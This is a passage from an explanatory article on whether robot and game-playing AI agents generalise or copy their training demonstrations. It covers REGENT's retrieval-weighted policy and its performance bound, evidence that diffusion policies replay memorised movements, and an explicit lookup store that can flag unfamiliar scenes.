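The memory held demonstrations from each of these environments, but the networks had not been trained on any of them. The comparison therefore shows that a few demonstrations from an environment can help an agent more than extensive training in other environments. JAT has only 193 million parameters, and far larger networks may adapt better.

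Sridhar and colleagues' own agent, REGENT, mixes the copied action with the output of a transformer that also sees the 19 nearest demonstrated states:

$$\pi(s) = e^{-10d}\,\pi_{\text{copy}}(s) + \left(1 - e^{-10d}\right)\pi_{\text{network}}(s)$$

The distance $d$ to the nearest demonstrated state runs from 0 to 1. The copied action gets 61% of the weight at a distance of 0.05 and 5% at 0.3. REGENT consistently beat plain copying, but it had not learned to work out an action by itself. With the copied action removed from the formula, the agent did no better than random in new environments, although the transformer could still see the demonstrations.

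REGENT still struggled with new robot bodies and very long games. Its theoretical guarantee is also weak. In an episode of $H$ steps, the agent's shortfall compared with the expert is at most

$$\min\left\{H,\; H^2\left(1 - e^{-10\,d_{max}}\right)\right\}$$

where $d_{max}$ is the distance from the most isolated state to its nearest demonstration. For 100 steps, this is below the trivial limit of 100 only if every possible state lies within about 0.001 of a demonstration.

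The other evidence concerns *diffusion policies*, networks that control robots by gradually refining random noise into a sequence of movements that suits the camera images. They work well after training on 50 to 200 demonstrations, though they often have over 100 million parameters. *Demystifying Diffusion Policies* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes that such a network memorises its training movements and replays those paired with the training image most similar to the current one.

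Researchers trained a neural network to control a robot arm grasping a cup, using one demonstration for each of 30 cup positions, then tested it with the cup between those positions. The network produced a movement that closely matched one of the four nearest demonstrations, rather than blending nearby movements as a network that generalised would. When the researchers replaced a camera image with a picture of a cat or a dog, the network still replayed a training movement, defaulting to one of a few when the image was unfamiliar. The arm still succeeds because the network receives a new image after each short sequence of movements and can switch to a different sequence.

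Whether a network copies its training examples depends on how much data it has. Chia, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies*, trained diffusion policies on an artificial task in which a single number determined which actions were valid and every observation had four equally good kinds of action. Each training observation came with one example action. With 1,000 examples, the network gave nearly the same action every time it saw a training observation, and it was the action in the data. With 100,000 examples, it almost never reproduced a training action, and its choices covered all four kinds, because it had begun to combine evidence from neighbouring observations. Chia and colleagues argue that typical robot datasets are in or near the range where networks memorise. A real task with more relevant dimensions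 would probably need many more examples to avoid copying, because the data required grows quickly with dimension.

We cannot tell whether an agent will generalise from whether it has an explicit store, because a network trained on sparse data can act as a lookup table with hidden entries, and a network that reads a retrieved episode can generalise from it. The advantage of an explicit store over a network that copies is that people can see which case the agent is copying and how far that case is from the current situation.

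He and colleagues built such a store for the cup task. A trained encoder turns the current images into a key, and the robot repeats the movement stored under the most similar key. On the familiar cup positions, the store matched the diffusion policy's 100% success rate. It chose a movement in 0.009 seconds, compared with the policy's 2.65, and used less than 1% as much memory.

Searching the store can also show that it contains nothing similar, a check the diffusion policy could not make when the cat appeared. When the encoder used images alone, a strict similarity threshold flagged all seven altered scenes tested. With a looser threshold, the store flagged only two and picked the right movement in the other five, so the strict threshold would have stopped the robot unnecessarily in those five.
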